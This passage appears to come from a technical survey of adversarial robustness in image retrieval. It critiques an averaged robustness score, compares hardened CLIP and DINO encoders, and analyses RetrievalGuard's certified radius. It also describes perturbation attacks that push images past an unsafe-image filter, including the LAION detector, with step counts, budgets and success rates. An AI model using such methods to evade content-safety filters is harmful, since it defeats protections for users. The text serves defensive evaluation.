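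The break-even column matters to an operator who expects only transferred attacks. Universal perturbations removed only about 16% of mAP on average when transferred between different landmark networks. A loss that size would leave the undefended bird model at about 45%, well above the hardened model's best case. The strongest transferred attacks on person re-identification removed about 70% of mAP, and the hardened model would probably do better against those. This comparison is rough because the losses are in mAP and the table uses R@1. An attacker who guesses which public weights the system uses has nearly full access to an undefended model, so hardening helps much more in that case.

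### One score for ten results

Zhou and colleagues compare defences by an Empirical Robustness Score, which averages ten results from nine white-box attacks. They leave out transferred, universal and black-box perturbations because these are harder to find, and argue that a model that resists the simpler white-box attacks should resist them too. The inequality above supports this argument for a well-optimised attack, but the argument fails if the gradients are masked.

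A useless model can also get a good average. The table shows the points of two defended models for bird photos, both trained with a sampling method that tends to pick distant negatives. Ranks are percentages of the gallery, with 0% at the top.

| Attacker's aim | Points | EST | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a gallery image | 2 × rank | 14.6 | 27.0 |
| Lower a gallery image | 100 − rank | 0.8 | 4.7 |
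| Raise a result by changing the query | 2 × rank | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Lower a result by changing the query | 100 − rank | 71.0 | 2.5 |
| Make the query resemble a random image | 100 × (1 − cosine) | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| Move the query's embedding | 100 × (1 − distance/2) | 99.4 | 15.1 |
| Same attack, scored by R@1 | R@1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Bring strangers closer than matches | R@1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Move towards the nearest wrong image | R@1 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
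| Push the top result out of the first four | Share that stay | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | | **20.6** | **12.6** |

The EST model has the higher score, but it finds the right species for only 6.3% of clean queries, compared with 18.5% for the ACT model. An attack moves its embeddings by only 0.013 and can give a query a cosine similarity of 1.000 to a random image. Both results would follow if the network gave all images nearly the same embedding. The model gets 99 points because its embeddings move so little, and one other result accounts for most of the rest of its score.

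The score also averages very different results in healthier models. The main ACT model for birds scores 33.9, but it averages about 50 on the six results for ranks, similarity and distance and about 9 on the four that show whether the right image stays at or near the top. The scoring is especially lenient for attacks that lower a gallery image's rank. On the product photos, ACT gets 89.5 points because an image from the top 1% of the results falls only to 10.5%, but in a gallery of 60,000 images that is about position 6,300, far below where shoppers are likely to look.

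### Robustness learned on one task, used in retrieval

The hardened CLIP encoders were trained without a ranking loss, so they can be used to test whether robustness carries over to image search. The researchers fine-tuned them on ImageNet photos with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They trained some with FARE, the source of ARAFT's anchor term, and others with TeCoA, which uses ImageNet's labels to train the encoder to match perturbed photos with the right class names. They also applied FARE to DINO, an image encoder trained without captions.

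In the landmark retrieval test, the attacker had access to the encoder but not the gallery, and took 100 steps at 4/255 to push each query's embedding away from its clean value. On the revised Oxford and Paris photos, the FARE version of CLIP did best among the hardened encoders, while ordinary CLIP lost almost all its mAP.

Another test used image search to detect pornographic images. The gallery held 500 safe images, 500 unsafe ones and 500 in between, and each query took the class of its nearest neighbour. The attacker collected 16 other images of the opposite class and moved the query towards them, using 200 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the budget used in training. The table gives the share of queries classified correctly.

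| Encoder | Unsafe, clean | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, clean | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

Robustness learned on ImageNet therefore carries over to retrieval, and FARE loses almost no clean accuracy in this test. The best encoder can differ by task, though. On a set of human judgements about which of two images looks more like a third, the TeCoA version of CLIP was more accurate under attack than the FARE version (81.9% versus 74.3%). FARE probably does better in retrieval because it preserves more of what the original encoder learned.

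These attacks transferred to an unseen gallery, but the attacker still had the exact encoder. The same paper also shows how much a test can overestimate a model's robustness when the attacker lacks one of its components. The LAION detector, a filter for a large public image dataset, consists of a CLIP encoder and a small trained classifier. At 8/255, it still recognised 28.2% of unsafe images when the attacker had only the encoder, but none when the attacker had both components.

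The proposed fix rejects an image if either the LAION detector or the FARE encoder flags it. This combination caught at least 91.0% of unsafe images when the two parts were attacked separately. An attacker with full access to the LAION detector would defeat it completely, and only the 82.8% that the FARE encoder catches alone would still be guaranteed. The combination also wrongly rejected most safe images under attack.

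### A guarantee for the nearest neighbour

A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, obtain one by adding random noise to an image many times, embedding each noisy copy and averaging the results. If h is the original network and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed embedding is

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\,[h(x+z)]$$

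A slightly altered photo produces almost the same cloud of noisy copies as the original, so the two averages must be close, however erratic the network is. For embeddings of length one, with Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$\|g(x)-g(x+\delta)\|\le 2\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)\right]$$

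Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

Let m be the query's margin, meaning its distance to the nearest wrong gallery image minus its distance to the nearest right one. If the query's embedding moves by less than m/2, neither distance can change by more than that, so a right image stays nearest. Combining the two facts gives the certified radius, the length below which no perturbation can bring a wrong image to the top:

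$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{m}{8}\right)$$

Suppose σ is 1 and the measured margin is 0.40. The system can only estimate the average embedding, so the method subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With Wu and colleagues' settings (100,000 noisy copies, embeddings of 128 numbers and 99% confidence), the allowance is 0.068, which leaves 0.332. The radius is then 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.5415), or about 0.21.

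A radius of 0.21 allows only a very small perturbation. Their photos have 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, so the radius covers a change of 53/255 to one value or about 0.14/255 to all of them. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 12.2, almost 60 times the radius. Better margins can't make up this difference, because two smoothed embeddings are at most 2 apart, which limits m to 2 and the radius to 1.35σ. The largest σ that Wu and colleagues tested was 1, which limits the radius to 1.35, while a change of 1/255 to every colour value has a length of 1.52.

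The smoothed model's certificate covers every attack within its radius, including transferred attacks and attacks not yet invented. It gives no guarantee beyond that radius, and the usual transferred perturbations lie far outside it. The model might still resist them, but only an experiment could show that.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on eBay product photos. With little noise, the system certified many queries at small radii but none at large ones. Adding more noise let it certify larger radii, but it found the right product less often. Training the network on noisy photos helped at every noise level. The system also has to reject queries whose margin is smaller than the sampling allowance, even when the top result is correct. It rejected 14% of queries for this reason with 10,000 noisy copies and about 4% with 100,000.

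Processing one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on a data-centre GPU. The gallery images also need smoothed embeddings, so preparing a gallery of 60,000 images at that rate would take one GPU about 125 days, and each new search would take another three minutes.

The guarantee applies only to the class of the top result. The rest of the list can change, and extending the guarantee to several neighbours is future work. The guarantee also assumes that the gallery images are unaltered, so it does not protect against a seller who plants a perturbed picture.
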